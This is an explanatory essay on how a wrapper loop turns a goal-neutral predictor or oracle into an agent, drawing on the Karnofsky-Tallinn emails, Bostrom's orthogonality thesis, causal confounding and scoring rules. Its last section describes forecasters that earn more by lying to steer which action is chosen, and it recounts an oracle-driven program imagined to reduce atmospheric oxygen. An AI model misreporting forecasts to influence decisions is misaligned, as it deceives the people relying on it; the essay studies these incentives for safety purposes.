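# Turning a Goal-Neutral Predictor or Oracle into an Agent for Any Objective

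## Predictors, oracles, tools and agents

A predictor is a system that takes information about a situation and gives probabilities for outcomes. A weather model is a predictor, and so is a language model, which gives probabilities for the next fragment of a text. An agent is a system that selects and carries out actions according to how well they serve an objective. A fairly short program can use a predictor to choose an agent's actions. The program queries the predictor about each available action, scores the predicted results against an objective, and carries out the action with the best score. This matters for safety because some proposals for safe AI rely on the difference between predictors and agents, in the hope that a system that only forecasts or answers questions has no aims that could go wrong.

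People have argued about this construction since at least 2011, partly for practical reasons and partly for philosophical ones. If turning a predictor into an agent takes little extra work, a laboratory that builds only question-answering systems does not prevent agents from being built, because someone else can do that work. A predictor that served every objective equally well would also suggest that high intelligence does not come with particular goals.

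### One forecasting program, put to different uses

A hypothetical bakery puts 40 loaves on the shelf each morning and throws away any left at closing time. The owner installs forecasting software that learns from three years of records of the date, the weather, the price of a loaf and the number sold.

In its simplest form, the software takes in the date and the weather and prints a probability, say 0.7, that the shop will sell more than 25 loaves tomorrow. This is written P(outcome | situation), where the bar means "given". The software is only a predictor, so it helps the owner order flour but not set a price, because price is not one of its inputs. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls such models action-unconditioned and notes that they average over the actions in their data. A forecast for Saturday would blend the Saturdays when a loaf cost €2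 with those when it cost €3.

If the software takes the price as an input too, it gives P(outcome | situation, action), the probability of each outcome given the situation and a particular thing the owner might do. It is now a world model. The term is a loose one: Zhu applies it to any learned representation that captures enough of an environment to support understanding, prediction or decisions, which lets in video generators and simulators. For choosing actions the narrower sense is the useful one, a predictor that gives the state or observation that follows from a given state and action. Suppose the bakery's world model puts nearly all its probability on 30 sales at €3, and on 40 sales at €2. (Whether old till records can really show what a change of price would do is harder than it looks, since the owner had reasons for charging what they charged on those days.)

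The software becomes an oracle if it gains a text box where the owner can type questions, such as "How many loaves would we sell on Saturday at €2?", and read the replies. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions".

A predictor's answers still have effects. A bakery owner who reads a low sales forecast for Saturday bakes fewer loaves, and then sells fewer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that oracles in general influence the world through users who act on their answers. A predictor is goal-neutral if these effects play no part in selecting its answers. A program that had drifted toward low forecasts because low forecasts come true (a shop with 20 loaves cannot sell 21) would not be goal-neutral, however accurate its record.

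The Scientist AI design is one current attempt at a goal-neutral predictor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do and what actions will cause from being an agent that makes predictions in order to bring something about. They propose a training process that never rewards an answer for its downstream effects. Whatever agency a user needs comes from explicit "scaffolding" code around the predictor. They also state that their guarantees do not preclude someone using the predictor as part of an agentic system, which is how the construction uses it.

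So far the baker has made all the decisions. To delegate some of them, the baker has to supply an objective, a rule that scores outcomes, usually written U(outcome), with U for utility. If U is the day's takings, a price of €3 scores 90 and a price of €2 scores 80. If U is minus the number of loaves in the bin, €3 scores −10 and €2 scores 0. The better price changes from €3 to €2, but the forecasts stay the same because the objective comes from outside the predictor. The wrapper is the code that queries the predictor, applies the objective to the answers and outputs an action.

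If the wrapper shows the winning price on a screen and the bakery's owner changes the label, the software is a tool AI, but if it sends the price straight to an electronic label on the shelf, the software is an agent. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on AI risk, wrote that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, based on the existing data. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

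Karnofsky did not count tools as oracles because the discussions of oracles he had seen described an AI that had its own goals and that people would have to confine or design with great care. The definition based only on outputs is more permissive because it leaves open what goes on inside an oracle. By that definition, Google Maps is nearly an oracle for the single question of which way to drive.

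### Decisions that run over many steps

Most decisions affect later ones. The standard framework for decisions in sequence is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines by five elements, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of possible states of the environment. For the bakery, a state might include the stock, the day of the week, the weather and the number of regular customers. A is the set of actions, here the prices the owner could put on the label. P gives the transition probabilities, which are the chances of each next state given the present state and the action. A world model is trained to estimate them. R is the reward, a number attached to each transition, such as the day's takings. γ is a discount factor, which makes rewards count for less the later they come. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything in the past that is relevant to what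 comes next.

The owner of a real shop never sees its whole state. They can count loaves, but not the regulars who are thinking of switching to the supermarket. Zhu therefore distinguishes states from observations, and lets a decision depend on the whole history of past observations and actions. In P(outcome | situation, action), "situation" means whatever information the predictor has, whether that is the full state or only this history.

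A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. "Charge €3, but €2 if it rains" is a policy. The owner's habits over the past three years are also a policy, called the behavior policy because they produced the records from which the software learned. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a plan covers. The return is the total reward collected over a course of action, which *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes as a plain sum, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, for an episode of T steps. Policies are judged by their expected return.

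The choice of horizon can change which action is best. Charging €2 instead of €3 on Monday reduces the bakery's takings that day by €10. Suppose it also brings in customers who spend an extra €4 in total on each of the next six days. Then €3 is better by €10 over a one-day horizon, but €2 is better by €14 over seven days. An objective such as "maximize takings" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how far ahead to count.

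*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* notes that finding a policy with a high return usually takes trial and error when no transition model is available. With a good world model, a program can compare policies before the bakery risks losing money on them. Zhu points out that the same data on actions and results can also train a system to predict which action comes next, what an action will lead to, or which action lay behind a result. In the bakery, that would mean predicting the price the owner will charge on a wet Tuesday, the sales at that price, or the price on a day when the shelves emptied by noon. According to Zhu, language models may learn some of each kind of prediction from ordinary text, which often describes what people did and what happened as a result. So there are other ways to get an action from a predictor besides the most obvious one, scoring each option in turn.

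### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The bakery's forecasts were equally useful for goals about takings and goals about waste. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a far more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent with almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

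Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", regardless of whether an agent's ends are reasonable or its conduct moral. To be intelligent in this sense, an agent built from a predictor must be able to plan as well as predict. The planning has to come from either the wrapper or abilities the predictor already has.

Bostrom allows for some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that just checking them would cripple the agent. One of his arguments for this version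 involves attaching an oracle to a less capable system that has a goal.

The thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence, or that any particular combination of intelligence and goal is likely. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, describes it as an assertion about the space of possible designs, which leaves open whether any researcher would want to build them. The thesis requires only that one suitable design exist for each goal, so it also allows for designs that suit some goals badly. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose specification only lets it care about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. Adapting it to care about making large diamonds out in the world would not be easy.

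### The claim, and three ways to read it

The claim under examination is that, given any capable predictor and any objective, a simple wrapper yields a capable agent for that objective.

An early version of this idea appears in emails between Holden Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky sketches a program modeled on Google Maps. It builds a utility function from the user's request, loops through every possible action, uses a prediction function to predict each action's outcome, scores the outcomes, and reports the best action to the user. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function would need to do anything that people and computers couldn't already do. Tallinn asked whether it would be "rather trivial" to add a main loop that used the predictor to maximize a utility function. One case he had in mind was a master program that repeatedly asks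 an oracle for the best packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send packets of data might not accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person.

"Trivial" can mean several things in an exchange like this, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest reading is that such an agent can exist. One working design would establish this, even if it were wasteful or relied on a predictor that nobody will ever manage to build. Bostrom's thesis requires only this reading. Armstrong also separates whether an agent with a given goal can exist in theory from whether people could build one, and he regards the case for buildable agents as less than a proof.

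The claim that building the agent takes little extra work or computation once the predictor exists is stronger. It depends on how many queries the agent needs and how accurate the predictor is about actions that nobody has tried. A bakery with 50 products and 10 possible prices for each has 10⁵⁰ possible price lists, so Karnofsky's loop over all actions would never finish in practice, although it takes only a few lines to write. Specifying the objective also takes work. Zhu assumes that the reward function is given, and remarks that designing an appropriate one is itself an engineering problem. Armstrong mentions the familiar case of programmers who put in exactly the goal they intended and later realize that it was not the goal they wanted.

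Yudkowsky's "strong form" of orthogonality holds that an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. This concerns the thinking the agent has to do once it exists, so it does not settle the separate question of what resources a builder needs to turn a predictor into the agent.

Finally, one can read the claim as a forecast that someone will build the agent. Whether that happens depends on what people want, what they fear and what their competitors are doing, even if the agent is easy to build. Karnofsky thought the main loop was probably trivial to add, yet wrote that the last thing a person with such a system should want, even a greedy one, was to let it loose to modify itself and take its own actions. A year later, the likelihood of people making tools into agents was part of a public dispute between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. The bakery's owner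 could connect the shelf labels in an afternoon and still prefer to change them by hand, because customers dislike a price that changes while they queue. The owner may reconsider if the bakery across the street has already connected its own.

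## The loop that turns predictions into choices

A hypothetical shop sells candles and can price them at €10, €12 or €15. The owner's world model forecasts a day's sales of 100 candles at €10, 90 at €12 and 60 at €15. To turn the forecasts into a decision, a wrapper goes through these steps:

1. List the available actions, here the three prices.
2. Query the predictor about what would follow from each one.
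3. Score the predicted outcomes with the objective, U.
4. Carry out the action with the highest expected score.
5. Observe what happens, add it to the record and start again.

In symbols, steps 1 to 4 are

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | h, do(a)) U(o)

Here a is a candidate action, o is a possible outcome, and the history h is everything the wrapper has observed so far. P(o | h, do(a)) is the predictor's probability that o follows if the agent does a after that history, where "do" marks an action that the agent itself sets. U(o) is the outcome's score. Σ adds up probability times score over all the outcomes, which gives the action's expected score. "Argmax" returns the action with the highest expected score, called a*.

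The table shows the candle shop's scores under three objectives.

| Price | Predicted sales | U = units sold | U = revenue (€) | U = minus units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −100 |
| €12 | 90 | 90 | 1,080 | −90 |
| €15 | 60 | 60 | 900 | −60 |

The wrapper picks €10 to maximize units, €12 to maximize revenue, and €15 to minimize units. Minimizing units might suit an owner who needs the remaining boxes to last until Christmas. As in the bakery example, the forecasts are the same for all three objectives.

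If each candle costs the owner €8, a wrapper that maximizes profit also picks €15, because profit is €420 at that price, compared with €360 at €12 and €200 at €10. A customer looking at the label couldn't tell whether the owner wants profit or is saving stock. The wrapper also needs the €8 cost as an input, because the sales forecasts don't include it.

For all of these objectives, an average forecast is enough. It is not enough if the owner needs €1,100 today to pay the rent, so that U is 1 if revenue reaches €1,100 and 0 otherwise. Suppose sales at €12 will be either 80 or 100, with equal probability, and the other two forecasts are certain. Average revenue is below €1,100 at every price, but actual revenue at €12 will be either €960 or €1,200. That gives €12 an expected score of 0.5 and makes it the only price that could cover the rent. This is why the formula scores each outcome before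 averaging.

Few real predictors output every possible outcome with its probability, so wrappers often work from samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) describes the exact expected reward as generally intractable, and estimates it by simulating a set of possible futures for each candidate. A language model can also serve as the predictor. In one prompt from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), the model is told that it is a world model, receives a state and a proposed action, and has to write a paragraph on what the agent will observe next. To estimate an expected score from such replies, a wrapper has to query the model several times and average the scores.

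### Karnofsky's program, line by line

On 13 May 2011, in his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky wrote a two-line program that computed a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, then printed it. The user still had to think of actions to test and then judge the results. On 18 May he expanded the program into the "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence), in which the code does both jobs.

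The first line calls `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())`, which turns the user's input into U. Karnofsky describes it as a function that understands what a speaker wants as well as a human would. The next line, `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions`, starts the loop. The list of actions is fixed in advance, and so is `$data`, a dataset too large for any human to process.

Inside the loop, `prediction_function($action,$data)` returns the outcome of the action. Karnofsky pictured this function as human predictive ability running on better hardware. It returns a single outcome where the formula has a probability for each. The program then applies `utility_function` to the outcome, compares the score with the best one so far, and stores the action if it has done better. (The starting value matters here. If the best score so far starts at zero, the candle shop that wants to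 minimize units never finds a leading action, because all its scores are negative.)

When the loop ends, `report($leading_action)` breaks the winning action into parts and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions. To make the program act, a programmer can replace this last line with something like `execute($leading_action)` and leave everything above it unchanged. In the part of his 2012 critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky adds that programmers can make this swap wherever the best action is calculated in a separate step, which he believed was the case in nearly all modern software. He was arguing that people could keep such a system as a tool, but the same separation lets them make it an agent.

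For the swap to work, someone has to connect `execute` to equipment that can perform the action, which is easy for an electronic price label and harder for most other things. Because `$data` is fixed, the program acts only once unless the programmer also adds an outer loop that feeds in new observations, like the "main loop" Tallinn had in mind. A commenter on the reposted critique asked whether the prediction function predicts what happens when people carry out the action or when the computer prints it. Printing "€12" sells 90 candles only if the owner then changes the label. Forecasts that allowed for owners ignoring the advice would be wrong for a program that sets the price itself.

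In Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, written in 2012, the main complaint about the program is how much it leaves out. Yudkowsky counts four "magical" components, and explains that the word is a term of art for parts whose workings nobody has described yet:

- the part that understands the user's objective
- the world model that predicts what actions lead to
- the planner that finds a good action without trying them all
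- the part that explains the result to the user

Yudkowsky's best evidence against Karnofsky's view that only prediction would need a breakthrough concerns the planner. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns will do to a Rubik's Cube, and the objective could hardly be clearer. Yet by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. So perfect prediction and a perfectly specified objective can still leave most of the work undone. (Google Maps doesn't check every route either.)

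The explanation is hard for a different reason. An accurate explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move would be a search tree with billions of positions. Yudkowsky warns that making the program favor plans people can understand creates a new problem, because it would then choose its reports partly for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky replied in the comments that the display could use a fixed procedure with no utility function. That would avoid the selection problem, but the reader would still face billions of positions.

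An agent doesn't need to explain anything, so replacing "report" with "execute" removes one of the four hard parts and makes the agent easier to build than a good tool in that respect. The change doesn't affect the difficulty of the other three. They are all easy for the candle shop, which has three prices, a sales forecast and a one-line objective. A request like "cure this disease" needs all three in a form that nobody had in 2012, and Karnofsky's pseudocode only names them.

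### Fixed plans, replanning and policies

When a decision takes several steps, the candidates can be whole sequences of actions, each scored by its total reward, or return. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) uses a very simple search. The program generates random action sequences up to a set horizon, predicts the states each would pass through, and picks the sequence with the highest return. The reward function is separate from the learned model, as in the candle shop.

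A wrapper could then carry out the whole sequence without looking at the results. Engineers call such a fixed plan open-loop. DTU Compute's *Lecture 2* (2025) describes closed-loop control, in which the controller selects each action only once it knows the current state. It adds that waiting brings no advantage in a deterministic environment, because the controller can work out every future state in advance.

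That is only true if the predictor is right. The 2017 program therefore executes just the first action of its best sequence, takes a new observation and plans again, a method known as model predictive control. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) uses the same method and explains that errors in the model do not accumulate because each new plan starts from the actual state.

Replanning still falls short of finding the best policy. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming, Lecture 1* shows why with a two-game chess match in which a player can choose timid or bold play for each game. Suppose timid play draws 90% of the time, bold play wins 45% of the time, and both otherwise lose. If the match is tied, it goes to a deciding game that the player has a 45% chance of winning.

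Playing boldly in both games wins the match about 43% of the time, and so does playing one game boldly and the other timidly, in either order. Playing timidly in both wins 36% of the time. The lecture's policy is to play timidly when ahead and boldly otherwise. With these numbers, it wins about 54% of matches, even though the player loses more games than they win with either style.

A wrapper that compares fixed plans and replans after the first game will choose well in the second. Before the first game, however, three plans have the same score, so the scores don't favor a bold opening over a timid one. If the wrapper happens to open timidly, the chance of winning stays at about 43%. A bold opening is better because a player who wins the first game can then protect the lead, but a fixed plan's score leaves out that later choice. To count it, the wrapper has to compare whole policies, and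 there are far more policies than plans. AIXI, the idealized case of the whole construction, compares them with unlimited computing power.

Some planners instead simplify further. In a method from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming, Lecture 8*, the planner sets every uncertain quantity to a typical value, solves the resulting problem as if nothing were random, takes the first action and repeats. According to lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal, this often performs well, but in some constructed examples it does strictly worse than the best fixed plan, which never takes in new information. The candle shop's rent shows how this can go wrong, since the typical forecast for €12 leaves out the only outcome in which the shop can pay it.

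### Outcomes, values or actions

So far the predictor has always supplied outcomes. It could instead supply something closer to the decision, such as an estimate of each action's expected score (its value) or just the best action.

| The predictor gives | Candle shop, for revenue | Left to the wrapper | If the owner's objective changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | "90 sales at €12" | List actions, score outcomes, pick the best | Replace U |
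| Values | "€1,080 at €12" | List actions, pick the highest value | Get new value estimates |
| Best action | "€12" | Carry it out | Get a new recommendation |

Values and recommendations save work, but they discard information. When the objective was to pay the rent, the values of the three prices were 0, 0.5 and 0. You can't tell from those values which price sells the most candles. An outcome predictor keeps that information, so its predictions can be used for either objective. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) names this as an advantage of planning, which can reuse the same world model for different reward functions without adapting it.

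Actual systems often mix the three. The survey *LaLa-World* (2026) reports that the planning systems MuZero and TD-MPC learn to predict rewards and values as well as how the world changes, while Dreamer trains a policy on futures generated by its world model. It also finds that more recent world models predict only future states, and that the goal is introduced only during planning. The construction applies most directly to these models, because their training doesn't involve the goal.

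*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this loop to a robot arm. Its predictor was trained on video and robot motions, with no language labels. In the main simulated test, the robot had to move a particular cube to a particular picture on a table. Every 20 steps, the system retrieved 12 recorded motions that fitted the arm's current position, predicted a compressed version of the video that would follow from each, and measured how well each prediction matched a written instruction. It then executed the motion whose prediction matched best. The instruction affected only the scoring, so the system could use the same predictor for every task.

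On 288 tasks with unfamiliar pictures and instructions, this system succeeded 87% of the time. Ten models that output motion directly from an image and an instruction averaged 22% after training on the same demonstrations. On the training tasks, the two approaches were about equal, at 92% and 90%. The direct models could still pick up and place cubes in the new scenes, but chose the wrong cube or destination.

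This is strong evidence that an outcome predictor can serve objectives it was never trained on. But the search was easy in this test, because the same 12 motions were enough for every task. Success also depended heavily on the scoring. When Li and colleagues replaced the predictions with the true outcomes, success rose to 93%, but it was only 33% when a smaller model scored the true outcomes.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) argues for the opposite approach. It studies AI agents that write many machine-learning programs, each of which can take hours to run, and keep the best. Its model reads two programs and estimates the probability that each would score higher than the other when run, without predicting anything else about the run. After training on 5,000 pairs with known results, the model picked the better program in 79.4% of new pairs, compared with 53% to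 62% for general-purpose language models.

Lee and colleagues also prove that predicting the outcome first can never beat the best possible direct choice from the same information, because the prediction uses only what the chooser already has and so adds no evidence. But the theorem compares ideal decision rules, and Lee and colleagues note that real models of limited size may still do better by reasoning through the outcome.

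Predicting everything can also lead to worse choices. In one example, program A succeeds 80% of the time and program B 30%, and each run also produces ten irrelevant yes-or-no log entries, which are "yes" 10% of the time for A and 90% for B. A crude model that has to fit one rate to all of a program's outputs estimates about 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so it always prefers the worse program. The example is artificial, but it shows how a predictor can use its limited capacity on details that don't matter to the decision.

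The two results are compatible because the objective changed in only one of the studies. Lee and colleagues always wanted the program with the higher test score, so they could build that objective into the model. If they wanted the fastest program instead, they would need new training data. Li and colleagues gave their system a new instruction for each task. Their robot experiment is therefore more relevant to the claim that one predictor can serve any objective, though a builder with a single fixed objective may do better to skip predicting outcomes.

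Even with a fixed objective, the model has to output the right quantity. Lee and colleagues describe a choice between an option that always scores 0.6 and a second that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second option wins more often, but its expected score is only about 0.31. A wrapper that receives only the name of the likelier winner will choose the second option and cannot detect the mistake.

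An oracle can also run the whole loop internally. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) contrasts a passive oracle, whose answers to a given query always follow the same probability distribution, with an "agentic" one that may break a goal into parts, call other models or tools, check the results and revise its plan before it replies. In both cases, the calling program just sends a query and receives a response. With an agentic oracle, the wrapper may need to make only one request. But if the oracle can also change files or databases, it may do something irreversible before the wrapper receives anything to score.

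## The difference between observing an action and choosing it

The loop's formula uses P(o | h, do(a)), the probability of an outcome if the agent itself sets the action. A predictor trained on past records gives P(o | h, a), the probability of the outcome in cases where somebody took the action. These can differ because whatever led people to take the action may also affect the outcome. Suppose the bakery's owner charged €3 mostly on days when a street market brought in crowds, and the records omit the market. The records will show high sales at the high price, and a wrapper that relies on them will charge €3 on a quiet day too.

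### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

A hypothetical hospital has records of 200 patients with the same disease, 100 severe cases and 100 mild. Its doctors gave a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

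The treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups. The treated patients still did worse overall, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Statisticians call severity a confounder, since it influences both the action and the outcome.

If the records leave out severity, a predictor trained on them will forecast 58% recovery with treatment and 72% without. A wrapper built to maximize recoveries will withhold the treatment from everyone, and 60% of patients will recover, compared with the 70% who would have recovered if it had treated everyone.

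The 58% is a correct answer to a different question. Someone who knows only that a doctor decided to treat a patient should expect a 58% chance of recovery, because the doctor's decision is a sign that the case is severe. The wrapper's decision is no such sign, because the wrapper has no information about severity. The two calculations differ only in their weights:

P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

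P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

The first calculation uses the shares of severe and mild cases among treated patients, and the second uses their shares among all patients. Statisticians call the second a back-door adjustment.

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, shows why the weights change. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that intervening on a variable from outside affects the variables downstream of it but not its causes. Setting the treatment therefore removes the arrow from severity to treatment and leaves the others in place.

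If the wrapper can see how ill each patient is, it compares 50% with 40%, or 90% with 80%, and correctly treats in both cases. Otherwise it needs the adjustment, which requires knowing whether severity affects treatment or treatment affects severity. Suppose a second hospital has the same table, but its doctors chose patients at random and assessed severity a week later, after the treatment had made many of them worse. There, treating everyone really would give 58%, and withholding the treatment would be right. A predictor cannot distinguish the two hospitals using the table alone.

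Continuing to run the wrapper at the first hospital won't correct its mistake. Once it treats nobody, the recorded recovery rate for untreated patients falls from 72% toward 60%. The rate for treated patients stays at 58% because there are no new ones, so withholding treatment always looks at least slightly better. If the wrapper instead treated a randomly chosen tenth of new patients, about 70% of those treated would recover, compared with 60% of the rest.

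### Models that take their own outputs as evidence

A similar fault affects programs that imitate people by predicting what they would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that box. A model trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had been told.

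Every box opened in the recordings held the prize, so P(prize | box opened) is 1 for both boxes. When the model has to choose, it has no tip and picks at random. Whichever box it picks, it gives the prize a probability of 1, but it will find the frog half the time. The correct probability is P(prize | do(open)) = 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence of a fact that only the expert knew.

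The error can grow over repeated choices. In a second example, a gambling machine has one arm that pays out 75% of the time and four that each pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which arm is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Ortega and colleagues tested two versions of an imitator of this expert, each in three runs of 20 rounds. The version that conditioned on its own past choices settled on a wrong arm in two runs. In one of these, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, won five times and never tried the best arm. The version that treated its past choices as interventions chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of every run.

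Three runs are only a demonstration, but the probabilities explain the result. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm as if some other arm is. A pull that wins nothing is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best. The conditioning version multiplies the two, so each time it pulls arm 3 and loses, it doubles the odds that arm 3 is best. The remedy is to drop the factor of six whenever the program itself made the choice. In symbols, with θ for the hidden fact,

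P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The ordinary formula has an extra factor, P(a | θ), for how likely the expert was to take the action. Without that factor, the program learns from the results of its actions and not from having taken them. The history h in the loop's formula includes the wrapper's own earlier actions, so they need this correction as well as the action under consideration.

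The correction is harder to apply to a large model trained only to continue sequences, because the model has no separate way to mark an action as its own. Ortega and colleagues suggest training the model with an expert who knows the hidden fact. The model predicts the expert's action and then takes one of its own, the expert says what they would have done, and training moves the prediction toward that answer. The expert must be available throughout, because recordings are not enough. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help either, because that expert had been told something different. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem.

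Language models are exposed to the same fault because their output becomes part of their input. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose input doesn't establish who wrote a research paper. The model outputs "Maxwell" as a guess, and its later predictions treat Maxwell as the author, because people who state an author's name in writing usually know it. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible where the observations already reveal the hidden facts, and large where the observations are ambiguous and the model cannot gather more.

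Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also unlearn the fault without an expert, by training on its own attempts and their results. In their padlock game, ten of the 15 switches had the same correct setting every time. The correct settings of the other five were chosen at random for each game and known only to the expert players whose games served as training data. Those experts never needed a second try, so the model learned to predict success after touching the last five switches. Further training on the model's own games, with failures marked, reduced the gap between its predictions of success and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. Its rate of correct solutions rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training mostly corrected the model's forecasts about its own play.

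Developers of AI assistants routinely train language models on their own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues argue that this is one way such training improves them. Their experiments used only small models and simple games, and their argument is specifically about hidden facts. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a further problem: a program that copies whatever actions preceded a high score also copies actions that scored well only by luck.

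### When forecasts decide what gets tested

In these examples, the predictor learned from records that its forecasts had not affected. A builder might instead reward a predictor for accuracy while a wrapper acts on its forecasts. Asking for a separate forecast for each action prevents a forecast from making itself true. But only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome, so the predictor can increase its reward by influencing which action is chosen, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*.

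A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a number. It is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the highest expected score only by reporting honest probabilities. One such rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the result. A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score less.

Hudson recounts an example by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm, who first formalized the problem in 2010. Put in terms of a manager choosing between two plans, it works as follows. Plan 1 has a 50% chance of success and plan 2 has a 25% chance. The manager always takes the plan with the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the manager takes plan 1, and the expected log score is

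0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693

If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for plan 1, the manager takes plan 2, for which the forecast was honest. The expected score is then

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

The lie scores better because plan 2's result is easier to predict, and nobody checks the false 20% forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the manager always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this conflict for a single forecaster.

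Markets have the same difficulty. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who pays experts for improving forecasts about two software developers. The current forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert believes that A's chance is 70% and that B's forecast is correct. Correcting A's forecast earns the expert nothing, because the manager will still hire B and cancel the market on A. The expert can earn money by also pushing B's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

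Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every action if and only if every action has some chance of being taken. The condition is necessary because, if the manager will certainly not choose plan 2, an expert's expected score doesn't depend on what the expert believes about plan 2. Two experts who disagree only about that plan would then expect the same score from any given report, so no rule can make honesty the uniquely best report for both.

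For the other direction, Chen and colleagues divide each score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the manager takes the better-looking plan 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The forecaster's expected score is then

0.9 × (score for one plan ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for the other ÷ 0.1)

The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the two scores, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which plan is more likely. Honest forecasting gives an expected total of −1.255, and the lie about plan 1 gives −1.479.

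If an action has a 1% chance of being chosen, this solution multiplies its score by 100, and the manager's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The manager also has to be willing to hire the slower developer occasionally, which Chen and colleagues say is "simply not credible behavior". Software could keep such a promise more easily than a manager, but some actions are too harmful to take at random even once. Hudson adds that very small probabilities require large amounts of training data.

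Another option is to pay the forecaster in proportion to how good the result is. Hudson attributes this scheme to Oesterheld and Conitzer, and objects that a decision maker often can't write down a full utility function. When someone builds an agent from a predictor, they have already supplied one. But paying the forecaster this way gives it a stake in the outcome, which makes it an agent for the objective rather than a goal-neutral predictor.

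Hudson's own solution uses at least two predictors and scores each one by how far it beats the average of the others. A predictor gains no advantage by steering the choice toward an easy-to-predict action, because the others benefit just as much. In the main version, the decision maker takes the most favorable forecast for each action and chooses the best. Hudson proves that in equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, the decision maker always takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions have no strict incentive to be honest. A different decision rule, which always chooses an action the predictors disagree about, does create that incentive, but even slight errors would make it choose at random.

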